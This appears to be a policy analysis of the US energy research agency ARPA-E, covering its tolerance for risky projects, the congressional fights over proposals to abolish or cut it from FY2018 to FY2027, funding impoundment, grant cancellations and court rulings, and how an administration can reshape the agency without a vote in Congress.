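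The 2017 committee also explained why terminating projects, which Frelinghuysen had praised, could make researchers cautious. It cited a theory by the economist Gustavo Manso, who distinguished between improving a known technology and searching for a new one. Strict rules for ending projects can work well for improvements, but the search for something new needs tolerance of early failure and a long time horizon, because researchers who expect a quick cancellation will choose work that shows quick progress. ARPA-E tries to do both kinds of research, so it has to be strict enough to satisfy Congress without making its grantees cautious.

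A second committee reported in August 2026 and was more worried. ARPA-E had at first attracted talented people who could think "outside the box", as Lowry summarised the findings. Its hiring had since shifted towards people late in their careers or from national laboratories, and away from those with only industry experience. A large majority of program directors had never worked at a startup. The committee recommended hiring from a wider mix of career stages and using performance measures that reward risk-taking.

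That recommendation implies that the existing measures do not reward risk enough. The committee had little reason to exaggerate the problem. ARPA-E paid for the study, and two members had declared conflicts of interest, one because she oversees staff with ARPA-E funding (National Academies, 2026). If these ties influenced the committee, they probably made it kinder to the agency.

The hiring shift may not mean that ARPA-E became more cautious. A scientist near the end of a career may worry less about the next job and so be freer to back a strange idea. Someone from a national laboratory may know more about early-stage science than a former startup executive does. Lowry did not link the change to Solyndra, which had failed 15 years earlier. A more ordinary explanation is that ARPA-E's jobs last only a few years, which may make them easier to accept for people who can return to a laboratory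 or are about to retire.

Both committees asked ARPA-E to do more with the lessons from unsuccessful projects. The second request, nine years after the first, suggests that the agency had not done enough. One would expect officials who fear headlines to be reluctant to publicise failures. But ARPA-E could also be reluctant because it promises to keep companies' information confidential, and a candid account of why a battery failed could reveal a company's secrets. Majumdar told the House that confidentiality was critical to attracting good proposals.

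### Why the agency might play safe anyway

The pressure to show results probably matters more than the memory of Solyndra. Program directors leave after a few years and Congress sets the budget every year, but most new energy technologies take much longer to reach the market. ARPA-E therefore needs an early sign of success, and it has relied on follow-on funding, the money a project raises from other sources after its award.

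Officials began publicizing private investment in ARPA-E companies before Solyndra failed. In February 2011, Energy Secretary Steven Chu named six ARPA-E awardees that had together raised more than $100 million from investors. In August, Vice President Biden named five more that had raised another $100 million. Broun's staff checked all 11 and found that 10 had already raised private money before or at the time of their awards, about $79 million in total. That total was somewhat inflated because it included $10 million that the battery company 24M received on the day of its award, which the staff also counted as follow-on funding. Two other companies had raised less than $1 million each.

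The objection still has force, because a company that has already attracted investors is more likely to attract them again, whether or not the award improves its technology. An agency that wants good follow-on funding figures has a reason to choose such companies, and Broun's staff thought those awards were not risky enough. The award may also attract investors by acting as a seal of approval. A chief executive told ARPA-E's David Danielson that his company would never have raised its new venture capital without the award, although the investors had committed the money before the research began.

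Follow-on funding also encourages the agency to announce successes early. Majumdar told House appropriators in March 2012 that Envia Systems, a battery company with a $4 million award, had doubled the energy density of a rechargeable lithium-ion battery to 400 watt-hours per kilogram, which he said would halve the cost of a battery pack. Envia had announced the result a month earlier at ARPA-E's conference. A car battery must also be safe, cheap to manufacture and able to survive many charges, so a funder that presents a laboratory result as a breakthrough may later have to explain why the product is not on sale.

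In 2017 a National Academies committee warned that pressure to show short-term successes would risk harming ARPA-E's mission, in a passage reproduced by SSTI, a non-profit that follows innovation policy. The emphasis on demonstrable success has persisted. *Unlocking the next source of US energy dominance* (Prochaska, 2026) begins its account of the agency's results with the $15.2 billion that nearly 270 projects had attracted. That figure counts any commercial money a project received after its award took effect, so it does not separate investors whom the research persuaded from those who would have invested anyway. The Department of Energy (2025) likewise assured Congress that projects faced "strict technical and commercialization milestones", which let the agency move money to the most promising technologies. Such language may be partly salesmanship, but program directors who must meet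 these expectations have a reason to avoid ideas without an obvious customer.

ARPA-E also launched a programme called SCALEUP in 2019. It funds earlier grantees whose technologies have worked, to help them turn a prototype into something that a company can manufacture and sell. SCALEUP receives about $40 million a year, roughly 11 percent of the FY2026 appropriation. The 2026 committee wanted Congress to raise it to $120 million and to add the money to the agency's overall budget. Without that addition, SCALEUP would take about a third of the appropriation, leaving much less for untested ideas.

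SCALEUP lowers the technical risk of the portfolio, but it is an odd choice for an agency that fears another Solyndra. Companies at this stage are hiring workers and planning factories, so local newspapers and members of Congress will notice if they fail. Officials who mainly wanted to avoid such a headline would have kept the money in university laboratories.

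## How did the proposals to abolish ARPA-E fare in Congress, and why?

Congress rejected every proposal to abolish ARPA-E. President Trump proposed closing the agency in all four budget requests of his first term, for FY2018 to FY2021, and over those years its appropriation grew from $306 million to $427 million. In his second term he has asked for deep cuts instead, with more success. For FY2026 Congress gave ARPA-E $350 million, well above the roughly $200 million he requested but 24 percent less than the year before. A House committee has since proposed $300 million for FY2027.

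### Requests and appropriations since FY2017

The amounts below are in millions of dollars, without adjustment for inflation. A dash marks a bill for which no figure is given.

| Fiscal year | Budget request | House bill | Senate bill | Enacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 350 | 306 | 325 | 306 |
| 2018 | 20 (closure) | 0 | 330 | 353 |
| 2019 | closure | 325 | 375 | 366 |
| 2020 | closure | – | – | 425 |
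| 2021 | closure | – | – | 427 |
| 2022 | 500 | – | – | 450 |
| 2023 | 700 | – | – | 470 |
| 2024 | 650 | – | – | 460 |
| 2025 | 450 | – | – | 460 |
| 2026 | about 200 | – | – | 350 |
| 2027 | 200.3 | 300 (committee) | draft published November 2026 | none by early December 2026 |

Barack Obama sent the FY2017 request, and Joe Biden sent those for FY2022 to FY2025. Obama also wanted another $150 million for ARPA-E from outside the yearly appropriations process, which Congress did not provide (Ambrose 2017, *Final FY17 Appropriations*). The $20 million in the FY2018 request was to pay staff to wind the agency down.

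House Republicans had tried to shrink ARPA-E before Trump took office. After their low offer for FY2013, they proposed only $50 million for FY2014, but Congress eventually provided $280 million. By 2016 they had softened, and their committee's bill for FY2017 gave the agency 5 percent more than it had received the year before. A year later the same committee accepted Trump's proposal to close the agency.

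From FY2020 to FY2025, presidents' budget requests for ARPA-E ranged from closure to $700 million, but Congress appropriated between $425 million and $470 million each year. Congress seems to have had its own view of how large ARPA-E should be, which neither hostile nor supportive presidents changed much. That makes the drop to $350 million in FY2026 harder to explain than Congress's rejection of the closure requests.

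### The case for closing the agency

The Trump administration's main argument for abolishing ARPA-E was that private investors are better placed to do this work. It said much the same about a large part of the Department of Energy's applied research, according to *Final FY18 Appropriations* (Thomas, 2018), a report for the American Institute of Physics.

The argument for leaving this research to private investors is stronger than its short versions suggest. Investors have their own money at stake, and they can stay with a company for a decade, replace its managers and introduce it to customers, while an ARPA-E award usually ends after about three years. A grant can also displace private money. A founder who can raise $2 million by selling a fifth of the company or by accepting a government grant will take the grant and keep the shares, even if the investor was ready to sign. The public then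 pays for research that would have happened anyway.

A second argument is that ARPA-E duplicates other programmes. In FY2017 the Energy Department had four offices for applied research, covering renewable energy and efficiency, nuclear power, fossil fuels and the electricity grid. Together they received about $4 billion, 13 times as much as ARPA-E, which works across all these fields rather than in one of its own. Beacon Power's three awards show what can happen when several offices fund the same industry. If ARPA-E's methods are good, the argument goes, the larger offices could adopt them, and the department would need one fewer set of managers and reviewers. Rick Perry, Trump's first energy secretary, hinted at this in 2017 when he told senators that it was worth discussing whether the department had a "proper structure".

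The last part of the case is that when Congress limits total spending, money for ARPA-E has to come from something else. An administration could reasonably prefer to fund basic science, which no company can turn into a profit, over projects that already involve a company.

The overlap argument is the weaker of the two, mainly because the Energy Department's other applied offices could hardly have taken over ARPA-E's work while losing much of their own. *Standoff Looms Between House and Senate over DOE R&D Funding* (Thomas, 2017) reports that the administration's FY2018 request would have cut the renewable energy office by about 70 percent and the other three applied offices by 31 to 58 percent. The same request would have cut the department's Office of Science, which pays for basic research, by 17 percent. Someone who thinks the government should leave applied energy research to companies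 can consistently support all the applied cuts, but then duplication is not their reason for closing ARPA-E.

The argument about private investors is harder to dismiss. The best evidence against it is still GAO's finding that few of the runners-up who looked elsewhere found private backing. Marcy Kaptur of Ohio, the senior Democrat on the House energy and water subcommittee, made a more general case at a hearing in June 2017, where she worried that cuts to later-stage research would leave many good ideas in laboratories, too immature for industry to take over. Her point supports public funding for ideas at that stage, though it doesn't show that ARPA-E picks the ones that would otherwise be stuck. The objection is a better reason to check whether applicants could have raised the money privately, as Congress has since required, than to close the agency.

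### The fight over FY2018

The Trump administration announced in March 2017 that it wanted to eliminate ARPA-E. Congress was still finishing the FY2017 budget, more than five months into that fiscal year, and first responded by raising the agency's funding by 5.2 percent. On 18 May six Republican senators wrote to Trump asking him to maintain the Department of Energy's research programmes, arguing that spending on science and energy research had not caused the federal debt. Lamar Alexander of Tennessee and Lisa Murkowski of Alaska mattered more than the other four, because Alexander chaired the subcommittee that writes the Senate's version of the department's appropriation and Murkowski chaired the committee that writes the laws authorising its programmes.

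Trump sent the full request five days later. The Congressional Research Service's *The President's FY2018 Budget Request for the Department of Energy* describes a plan for an orderly shutdown of ARPA-E. Under the plan, $20 million would pay for staff, and another $45 million left over from earlier years would pay for overseeing existing awards until they finished. The administration expected to close the office in FY2019. Because ARPA-E sets aside the full cost of a project at the start, legislators could vote for closure without cutting off projects halfway.

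Closing ARPA-E would have saved $286 million compared with FY2017, a little under 1 percent of the Department of Energy's budget. In the same request, the administration asked for an extra $993 million for the agency that maintains US nuclear weapons.

Perry did not push hard for the administration's proposals, and told the appropriations subcommittees that they would not be the final word. When Murkowski said she was a "big fan" of ARPA-E and asked why he wanted to eliminate it, he neither defended the plan nor disowned it. Alexander said of the closure, "That's not what we're going to do," and added that he and other senators considered the agency a "big success". He suspected that its opponents associated it with climate policy, and argued that its purpose was much broader.

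The House appropriators published their bill on 27 June with no money for ARPA-E, the only research agency they agreed to close. They resisted much of the rest of the request. They kept the Office of Science at its existing level and limited cuts to the fossil, nuclear and grid offices to 5 percent, though they still cut the renewable energy office by 47 percent.

Rodney Frelinghuysen, the New Jersey Republican who had praised ARPA-E in 2012, now chaired the full House Appropriations Committee. At a hearing a week before the bill came out, he raised concerns about the administration's cuts to nuclear energy and fusion, and mentioned the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory in his home state. Thomas did not record him saying anything about ARPA-E. Committee members had a limited sum to divide, and they agreed to give the nuclear weapons agency almost 8 percent more. ARPA-E was easy to cut because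 it runs no laboratory and employs few people in any member's district. That explanation is an inference, since the committee did not include an argument against the agency's work with its bill.

Some House members may also have expected the Senate to restore the money, and so seen little risk in accepting the president's proposal.

The Senate stopped the proposal to abolish ARPA-E. Alexander's subcommittee wrote a bill that gave the agency $330 million, an 8 percent rise, even though Senate leaders had cut his allocation for non-defence programmes by about 2 percent from the previous year. His support for ARPA-E was therefore not the result of a generous budget.

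Since 2011 a federal law had capped the total that Congress could appropriate each year, and early in 2018 the two parties agreed to raise the caps. The final law, passed in March, gave ARPA-E $353 million, more than either chamber had proposed. It was the agency's highest annual budget up to then, excluding the one-off stimulus money of 2009. The negotiators restored the agency's funding "with no further comment", as Thomas put it, so nobody published a reply to the administration's case.

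The caps deal probably explains the size of ARPA-E's increase but not its survival. Nearly all of the department's applied research got more money. The nuclear office received 19 percent more, the renewable energy office 11 percent, the fossil research programme 9 percent and the grid office 8 percent. ARPA-E received 15 percent more, a larger increase than most, even though one chamber had voted to shut it.

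### Three more requests and a new law

Trump again proposed closing ARPA-E for FY2019. This time House appropriators proposed $325 million, Senate appropriators proposed $375 million, and ARPA-E received $366 million. The argument was largely over after that. Democrats won control of the House in the 2018 elections, and Congress appropriated $425 million and then $427 million despite the next two closure requests.

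In December 2020 Congress passed the Energy Act of 2020, the first broad energy law in more than a decade. It authorised $435 million for ARPA-E in FY2021, with increases of about 15 percent a year until FY2025. It also required the second National Academies review, which came out in August 2026 and strongly endorsed the agency (Hiar 2026, *Trump funding cuts threaten US energy innovation, National Academies warns*). Trump signed the act in a package with the year's appropriations and a round of pandemic relief.

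The act does not explain ARPA-E's survival, because Congress had already decided how to answer all four closure requests when the act passed. The previous funding authorisation had run out after FY2013, so ARPA-E had no current authorisation for most of the period when it was under threat, yet its appropriation still grew.

Congress also did not fund the growth that the act authorised. The appropriation was $8 million below the authorised sum in FY2021 and $301 million below it in FY2025. Biden asked for more than Congress gave in each of his first three budgets, even though his party controlled both chambers when Congress settled the first two. Legislators of both parties liked ARPA-E enough to authorise ambitious sums, which committed no money, but they stopped at about $470 million when they had to take the money from other programmes.

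### Which parts of the defence mattered

Most accounts of ARPA-E's survival only list its various kinds of supporters. The FY2018 fight allows something closer to a test of which ones mattered, because House appropriators accepted closure and Senate appropriators refused it. Republicans controlled both chambers, lobbyists wrote to members of both, and members of both could look up which awards had gone to their constituents. Whatever made the difference must therefore have been stronger in the Senate.

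Alexander may be one reason the proposals failed. As chairman of the subcommittee, he wrote the first draft of the Senate bill, and he had publicly rejected closing the agency before the House acted. He also had allies in both parties. Dianne Feinstein of California, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, attacked the whole budget request, and Murkowski defended the agency as chair of the Senate energy committee.

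The other possible explanation is the Senate's rules. Most bills there need 60 votes to end debate, and Republicans had only 52 seats in 2017, so an appropriations bill needed some Democratic votes to pass. In the House, the majority could pass its bill alone. The FY2018 episode doesn't show which explanation matters more, because the Senate had both a chairman who wanted to save ARPA-E and rules that would have made it difficult to abolish.

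In January 2026 the Senate passed the FY2026 energy and water bill, as part of a larger package, with 82 votes. Alexander, ARPA-E's best-placed Republican supporter, had retired in January 2021, yet the agency still avoided a proposed 57 percent cut, though it lost $110 million. The two episodes are at least consistent with the rules explaining ARPA-E's survival and the chairman explaining its growth, but that division is too neat to be a full explanation.

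The lobbying is harder to credit. Universities, scientific societies and business leaders wrote letters. The American Energy Innovation Council, a group of executives that included Bill Gates, had called for ARPA-E to receive $1 billion a year. Such endorsements from prominent private investors helped counter the claim that the private sector was better placed to do the work. But Congress never came near $1 billion, and the Energy Sciences Coalition's lobbying in 2025 did not stop ARPA-E from losing almost a quarter of its budget. Lobbying may have given Republicans who favored ARPA-E a respectable reason for opposing their president, but there is little sign that it set the level of funding.

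The spread of awards across the country, which supporters also point to, probably counted for less than it seems. Divided evenly among the 435 House districts, ARPA-E's awards since 2009 come to about four projects and less than $600,000 a year per district. The real distribution is uneven, so a few members have much more to protect and many have almost nothing. House appropriators knew where the awards had gone when they voted for closure in 2017. Senators represent whole states, so each is more likely to have a grantee to defend, and the spread may have helped a little more in the Senate.

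Local jobs did affect how Congress viewed the wider budget request. At the 2017 hearings, Feinstein listed the share of employees that national laboratories would lose under the administration's request, including 41 percent at Ames in Iowa and 33 percent at Oak Ridge in Alexander's own state. Kaptur cited an estimate that about 7,000 technical experts would be laid off. Most of those jobs were unrelated to ARPA-E, but the threat of losing them turned members of both parties against the whole request. Alexander repeatedly said that Congress could not balance the budget "on the backs of the national labs", the national parks, medical research and defence.

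It helped ARPA-E that the proposal to abolish it reached Congress alongside many other unpopular cuts. The administration had also proposed closing a research hub for modelling nuclear reactors, and Congress instead increased the hub's funding by 23 percent. Even an agency with lukewarm support might well have survived that year. Alexander's subcommittee probably had more effect on how well ARPA-E did than on whether it survived.

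In Thomas's account of the 2017 hearings, nobody called for closing ARPA-E because too many of its projects had failed. The administration objected to the government doing this kind of work at all, and would have objected even if every project had succeeded. Congress's refusal to close the agency is therefore good evidence that it had political support, but much weaker evidence that this support would survive a scandal. ARPA-E has never faced a threat of closure and a failure as notorious as Solyndra at the same time.

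### Why the cuts got further than the closure requests

The second Trump administration requested $200 million for ARPA-E for FY2026, rather than zero. In January 2026, after a 43-day government shutdown the previous autumn, Congress passed a spending package that negotiators from both parties had agreed on. The package "largely rejects drastic cuts" to science, according to *Science Escapes Largest Cuts in Latest Budget Bills* (2026) in Eos, a publication of the American Geophysical Union. In *Congress Passes Fiscal Year 2026 Energy Funding Bill* (2026), the law firm Holland & Knight judged the package's energy cuts milder than those in the president's request or in the bill the House passed in September 2025.

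Congress restored $150 million of the $260 million that the administration wanted to cut from ARPA-E, or 58 percent. In FY2018, it had restored more than the full proposed cut.

A shortage of money does not explain the difference. In 2018 ARPA-E grew along with nearly every programme around it. In 2026 it shrank even though the energy and water bill as a whole grew by about 1 percent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development* (2026), so the cut was a choice to spend the money on other things.

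It probably mattered that the administration asked for a cut this time instead of abolition. Legislators who like an agency can refuse to abolish it, but a proposed cut of 57 percent leaves room to settle somewhere in between, and both sides can claim to have won. Congress settled on $350 million, $20 million above the midpoint between the $200 million request and the existing $460 million. For FY2027 the administration again asked for $200 million, and the House committee proposed $300 million, $25 million above the new midpoint. Congress does not have to bargain like this, and two years are too few to prove a pattern. But if it continues, repeated compromises could reduce ARPA-E's budget more than the proposals to abolish it ever did.

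ARPA-E's defenders had changed too. Alexander had retired, and Feinstein had died in 2023. Susan Collins of Maine and Patty Murray of Washington, the Republican and Democratic leaders of the Senate Appropriations Committee, both defended research spending when they announced the FY2026 package, but neither mentioned ARPA-E in the statements that Eos quoted. General support for science may prevent an agency from being abolished without preventing negotiators from choosing it for cuts.

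The administration also planned to direct ARPA-E towards artificial intelligence, fusion fuels, critical minerals and other presidential priorities, according to *President's FY 2027 Budget Request for the Department of Energy*, a summary by ASME, the mechanical engineers' professional society. Republicans who defended the agency in 2017 had to oppose the president openly, but those who like these subjects can now support both by voting for a smaller ARPA-E that does what he wants.

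This shift helps explain why the House reversed its position on ARPA-E. In 2017 House appropriators gave the agency nothing but kept about half of the renewable energy office's budget. In 2026 they accepted the administration's proposal to end research funding for wind and solar power, but added $100 million to the administration's request for ARPA-E. If Alexander was right that the early hostility came from the agency's association with climate policy, that association seems to have weakened. But the agency's new supporters may want different research from its old ones, and their support could depend on which subjects it funds.

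The end of the Energy Act's authorised sums after FY2025 is a less convincing cause of the cut, because appropriators had ignored those sums while they were in force and had raised ARPA-E's funding when there were none. It did coincide with the cut, though, and it removed a number that supporters could quote.

ARPA-E can pay for less research now than when Trump first tried to close it. Its $350 million for FY2026 is 14 percent more than it received for FY2017, but US consumer prices rose by roughly a third over the same period. The House committee's $300 million for FY2027 would be lower than the FY2017 figure even before adjusting for inflation.

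### Where the FY2027 budget stands

Trump sent his FY2027 request to Congress in April 2026. Democrats attacked the proposed cuts to ARPA-E and other science programmes when Energy Secretary Chris Wright appeared before four committees that month, according to Holland & Knight's *Key Takeaways From The U.S. Department Of Energy's FY 2027 Budget Hearings* (2026). The House Appropriations Committee then approved its bill by 34 votes to 25, as Defense Daily reported in *House Appropriators Pass Energy And Water Bill With Less NNSA Funds*. The bill includes $300 million for ARPA-E, which would restore two-thirds of the administration's proposed cut. The committee also rejected some of the president's new proposals, including an office to commercialise fusion power, so it was not simply moving ARPA-E's money to his preferred projects.

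The Senate was slower, and its appropriators were still stuck in late July (Picon, 2026, *Energy, enviro spending work teeters in the Senate*). On 12 November the Republican-led Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published the text of its energy and water bill. Its notice gave no figure for ARPA-E. The draft would provide $54.2 billion for the whole department, according to Defense Daily's *Senate Energy & Water Draft Would Spend More Than House on NNSA*, compared with $50.4 billion in the House committee's version. That difference is a poor guide to ARPA-E's share, because the Senate draft spends more on nuclear weapons and on cleaning up old weapons sites. The proposals for other science agencies are a slightly better guide. Senate Republicans proposed modest increases for the National Science Foundation and for NASA's science programmes, while House appropriators wanted to cut them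 by 20 and 17 percent (McKenzie, 2026, *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed*).

In early December 2026 Congress had still not passed a final bill. A stopgap law was holding spending at the previous year's levels until 11 December, which for ARPA-E meant a rate of about $350 million a year. Chuck Fleischmann, the Tennessee Republican who leads the House energy and water subcommittee, had said in October that he expected the bill to pass before that date.

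Democrats have less reason to hurry because they won both chambers in November and will take control in January. Murray, who is likely to lead the Senate Appropriations Committee, wants another stopgap until then, according to Education Week's *Senate GOP Proposes Steady Education Funding, Setting Up Budget Showdown* (2026). If she gets it, Democrats will write the FY2027 bills, but they will still need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. ARPA-E could then get more than the House committee's $300 million. A return to $460 million is less certain, since Murray was among the negotiators who settled on $350 million for FY2026.

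## What can an administration do to the agency when Congress refuses to close it?

An administration can hold back the agency's money, cancel awards already made, change what the agency funds, or let its staff shrink, all without a vote in Congress. The two Trump administrations have done the first three at ARPA-E, although they appear to have cancelled few awards.

### Withholding money

In 2017, before Congress had voted on the proposal to close ARPA-E, the agency stopped committing $91 million, equal to 30 percent of that year's appropriation. The FY2018 request had set aside $45 million of leftover money for the shutdown and asked Congress to cancel another $46 million. The Energy Department told ARPA-E to hold both sums as if Congress had already agreed.

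The Impoundment Control Act restricts this practice. Congress passed it in 1974, after President Richard Nixon had released only about half of the money it provided to the states for controlling water pollution. By default, a president must commit whatever Congress appropriates. To do otherwise, the president must send Congress a "special message" stating the amount and the reasons, and propose either a deferral or a rescission. A deferral postpones spending, and is allowed only to prepare for contingencies, to save money through greater efficiency, or where another law permits it, not because the president dislikes a programme. A rescission asks Congress to cancel the money for any reason, including policy. If Congress does not pass a bill agreeing to the cancellation within 45 legislative days, the president must release the money.

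The withholding at ARPA-E came to light because Eddie Bernice Johnson of Texas, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, asked GAO to investigate, according to the committee Democrats' *GAO Finds Trump Administration Illegally withheld ARPA-E Funds* (2017). ARPA-E officials told GAO about the order. The department's lawyers acknowledged only "limited oral conversations" about withholding money, and said they had since reminded the offices involved of the law. In December, GAO concluded in *Impoundment of the Advanced Research Projects Agency-Energy Appropriation* (2017) that ARPA-E had broken the Act, because Trump had sent no special message and a budget request does not count as one. By then the department had released all the money, so GAO took no further action.

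ARPA-E got its money back partly because its project funds do not expire. If an agency's appropriation lasts a single year, the same delay could run past 30 September, and the agency would lose the money permanently.

The department was also holding up new awards that year, and GAO found that this was legal. On 6 April 2017 the department's deputy chief of staff told ARPA-E, without putting it in writing, to stop negotiating awards. In May the department began a formal review of new funding across all its programs. Reviewers asked whether a law required the funding, whether congressional reports described it, whether it suited the administration's priorities, how mature the technology was, and whether private companies were already paying for it. The last approvals for ARPA-E's waiting projects came in late August. The department cancelled only one of the agency's calls for proposals. That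 call sought lifelike three-dimensional images of distant people so that more employees could work from home, and the department cancelled it partly because companies were already funding the technology.

GAO's *New Process to Review Financial Assistance for Research Projects Created Uncertainty* (2018) draws on interviews with the teams behind 10 of the 68 projects affected by the freeze. All 10 teams thought they might need more time, and nine had put off hiring. One company laid off two of its 15 employees, and another team missed two months of a three-month planting season. ARPA-E officials asked the department three times what they could tell the teams, but the department never approved a message. The 10 teams were not a random sample, and they had an incentive to complain because they were waiting for money. Still, the legal delay probably did more immediate harm than the illegal one,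 because ARPA-E had not yet assigned the $91 million to any project.

GAO accepted the delay as "programmatic" because the department was checking that new awards matched its priorities. An administration can therefore slow an agency down somewhat without breaking the Act, provided it eventually spends the money. But *DOE broke impoundment act by blocking school funds, GAO finds* (Dabbs, 2025) reports that GAO ruled in July 2025 that the department had violated the Act again by blocking money for energy improvements in schools.

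### Cancelling awards already made

In 2017 the department decided to honour its commitments, even to selected applicants who had no signed agreement. The second Trump administration instead reviewed more than 20,000 existing grants and left thousands of recipients unsure for over a year whether they would be paid.

Between January 2025 and January 2026 the department cancelled 345 awards worth $11.1 billion and selected 30 new ones worth $3.6 billion, according to *DOE's 2025 in Review* (Kizer, Smith and colleagues, 2026). Most of the cancelled money was for large demonstration projects outside ARPA-E, such as hydrogen hubs and carbon capture plants. In April 2026 Energy Secretary Chris Wright said the department had almost completed its review of awards. Holland & Knight reported that the department had told more than 80 percent of recipients it would keep or modify their awards, and had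 reinstated over a dozen awards it had earlier cancelled. Most of the other cancellations stood.

ARPA-E lost little by comparison. The department announced in October 2025 that it was ending 321 awards, and only one of them came from ARPA-E, according to The Business Download. That award funded the University of Illinois to develop software for designing floating offshore wind turbines. A longer list that circulated a few days later included five ARPA-E awards worth $46 million, but the department did not confirm that the list was authentic.

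A dispute with Harvard also affected ARPA-E. In May 2025 the Department of Energy announced that it was ending about $89 million in grants to the university from ARPA-E and the Office of Science, without giving each office's share (*To Combat Race Discrimination, Energy Department Terminates Funding for Harvard University*, 2025). It cited racial discrimination by the university, a reason unrelated to whether the research was succeeding.

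Wright defended the October cancellations by saying that the Biden administration had rushed many awards through in its last months with poor documentation. According to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Termination of 223 Projects, Saving Over $7.5 Billion*, 26 percent of the 321 cancelled awards were made between the 2024 election and Trump's inauguration. A new administration has good reason to examine contracts that its predecessor signed just before leaving office. But that doesn't explain the other 74 percent, and many of the awards were far from new. The EFI Foundation's *Unpacking DOE’s October Award Cancellations* (2025) found that more than half, 165 of the 321, were due to end in 2025 anyway.

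### What the courts have decided

Several judges have ruled against the cancellations, but their rulings have mostly helped the recipients who sued. In January 2026 Amit Mehta, a federal judge in Washington, held that the department had violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection when it ended seven grants in states that had voted against Trump. A government lawyer had told him that the president could cancel every discretionary grant in such states, according to Law360's *City of Saint Paul, Minnesota et al v. Wright et al*. Mehta noted that the department had spared nearly identical projects in states that Trump won, E&E News' *Judge rejects Trump DOE grant cancellations in blue states* reported. He accepted that officials may take politics into account, but required a rational link between the government's interests and its choice of whose grants to cut. He rejected a separate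 claim that the department was punishing protected speech.

In April Mehta refused to forbid similar cancellations in future, because the department had reinstated the grants and the plaintiffs could not show that another cancellation was imminent (Mustafa, Martire and Ligon, 2025, *City of Saint Paul, Minnesota v. Wright*). In June another ruling overturned the cancellation of 11 projects worth $82.1 million (DiGangi, 2026, *Judge overturns DOE's cancellation of $82.1M in clean energy grants*).

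Recipients who cannot show political targeting have a harder time in court. The Supreme Court has sent challenges over individual awards to the Court of Federal Claims, which can order compensation but cannot restore a grant. Startups, unlike large companies, often cannot wait out that court's long backlog, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *One Year into the Trump Administration*. Many of ARPA-E's recipients are small companies.

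Two appeals court rulings in August 2026 went against the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). *Divided federal appeals court says Trump administration was wrong to terminate climate* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reported that six of ten judges found the EPA had probably broken the law when it ended grants under a $20 billion clean energy fund because of a policy disagreement. Congress had directed it to spend the money on that programme. The court put its decision on hold to give the government time to go to the Supreme Court. Three days after the first ruling, the second blocked a mass freeze on grants by the EPA and other agencies, but held that courts could not force the agencies to pay out the money (Guillén, *Appeals court blocks Trump’s mass freeze on Biden-era grants*, 2026).

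The reasoning about the clean energy fund would probably protect ARPA-E's recipients less, because Congress gives ARPA-E a lump sum for energy research in general. A department that cancelled a wind project and spent the money on a fusion project could say it was still doing what Congress had asked.

### What Congress wrote into the FY2026 budget

In January 2026, Congress responded to the cancellations through the explanatory report that accompanied the department's appropriation. The report states that the department "shall not terminate a federal award" on the grounds that the award "no longer effectuates program goals or agency priorities". Kizer and colleagues describe this as a clause in the FY2026 appropriations, which makes it sound stronger than it is. The Senate's earlier bill would have written limits on terminations into law, but negotiators dropped them from the final text, according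 to Holland & Knight.

The report accompanying a spending bill tells a department how the negotiators expect it to use the money, but only the text of the bill becomes law. Departments usually follow the report because the same committees will write their next budget, but a funding recipient generally can't win a lawsuit just by showing that a department ignored it. In 2017, the Energy Department's reviewers treated legal requirements and report language as two separate questions.

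The negotiators did put other limits on the department into the law. The department had tried in 2025 to pay universities less for overheads such as buildings and administration, and the bill text requires it to keep calculating those payments as it did in FY2024. The negotiators could evidently bind the department when they agreed to do so. The rule they agreed on for terminations is weaker. The department must notify both appropriations committees at least three business days before it ends a grant of more than $1 million, a threshold the average ARPA-E award exceeds. This gives members of Congress time to object, but the committees cannot block the termination.

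### Why the reason for ending a project matters

Researchers know that ARPA-E may end their projects if they miss milestones, but they negotiate those milestones before the work starts and can improve their chances by solving the technical problem. They cannot protect themselves from a political cancellation by doing better work, because an administration can cancel a project that is meeting every target.

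Suppose a small company is considering a three-year project and thinks there is a 10 percent chance each year that the government will cancel it for political reasons. The project has a 73 percent chance (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) of reaching the end, before accounting for technical failure. The company must still hire people and buy equipment, and a full application to ARPA-E often runs to more than 100 pages and takes 30 to 45 days to prepare. Some companies would not apply. Others would pick a subject that both parties like, and this political caution would narrow the research in a similar way to fear of technical failure.

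The Federation of American Scientists reports a growing belief among companies, local governments and community groups that federal awards may not survive a change of administration. Its account draws on workshops and interviews, not a survey, and the organisation strongly opposes the cancellations. One company's experience suggests that prolonged uncertainty about an award can be as bad as losing it. Zora Chung, a co-founder of the battery company ReJoule, said that some of her team felt relief when the department cancelled its $10 million award, which was not from ARPA-E, in October 2025, because the uncertainty had lasted since January. The number and quality of applications to ARPA-E's next open call would be better evidence of whether the agency's applicants have lost trust.

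Political cancellations may also make ordinary ones harder to defend. In October 2025 the department ended five battery and manufacturing awards worth $718 million, saying they were not "economically viable". That may have been true, but recipients had reason to doubt it because the department was also cancelling hundreds of awards that did not fit its priorities. If ARPA-E's applicants come to doubt "missed milestones" as a reason for cancellation, program directors will find it harder to stop projects that really have failed.

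An administration can fairly reply that elections are supposed to change what the government funds, and that no recipient is entitled to public money forever. But it can make those changes through new awards while keeping the promises already made.

### Changing what the agency funds

The easiest lawful tool is to redirect new awards. The FY2027 request states that ARPA-E "will focus on technologies promoting reliable, firm power", meaning electricity available at any hour in any weather. The Department of Energy plans up to two new focused programmes that year, along with the open call. The request doesn't mention emissions, although ARPA-E's governing law lists cutting them among the agency's goals. It doesn't name fusion or critical minerals either, but in 2026 the department was making new grants in both, and in long-duration energy storage, according to Grist.

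Not all of this change is political. The National Academies committee that reviewed the agency in 2026 also wanted it to move on from renewables and electric vehicles, because solar panels and lithium-ion batteries had become cheap. The committee suggested fusion, storage that could hold summer energy until winter, and ways to make steel and cement without carbon emissions. The administration's priorities overlap with that advice on fusion and storage, but its emphasis on firm power gives it little reason to fund cleaner cement.

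Program directors' freedom makes it harder for the White House to dictate what ARPA-E researches. However, the agency's director usually makes the final choice of projects, and the president chooses the director. An administration can therefore change the agency's research over a few years without cancelling anything.

### Staff and vacancies

ARPA-E's short terms make it unusually easy for an administration to weaken the agency by leaving jobs unfilled. If program directors' terms were evenly spread over three years and nobody renewed, a one-year hiring freeze would cut their number by a third. Leaving the agency director's job vacant would also mean that nobody had a clear mandate to defend the agency or approve unusual projects.

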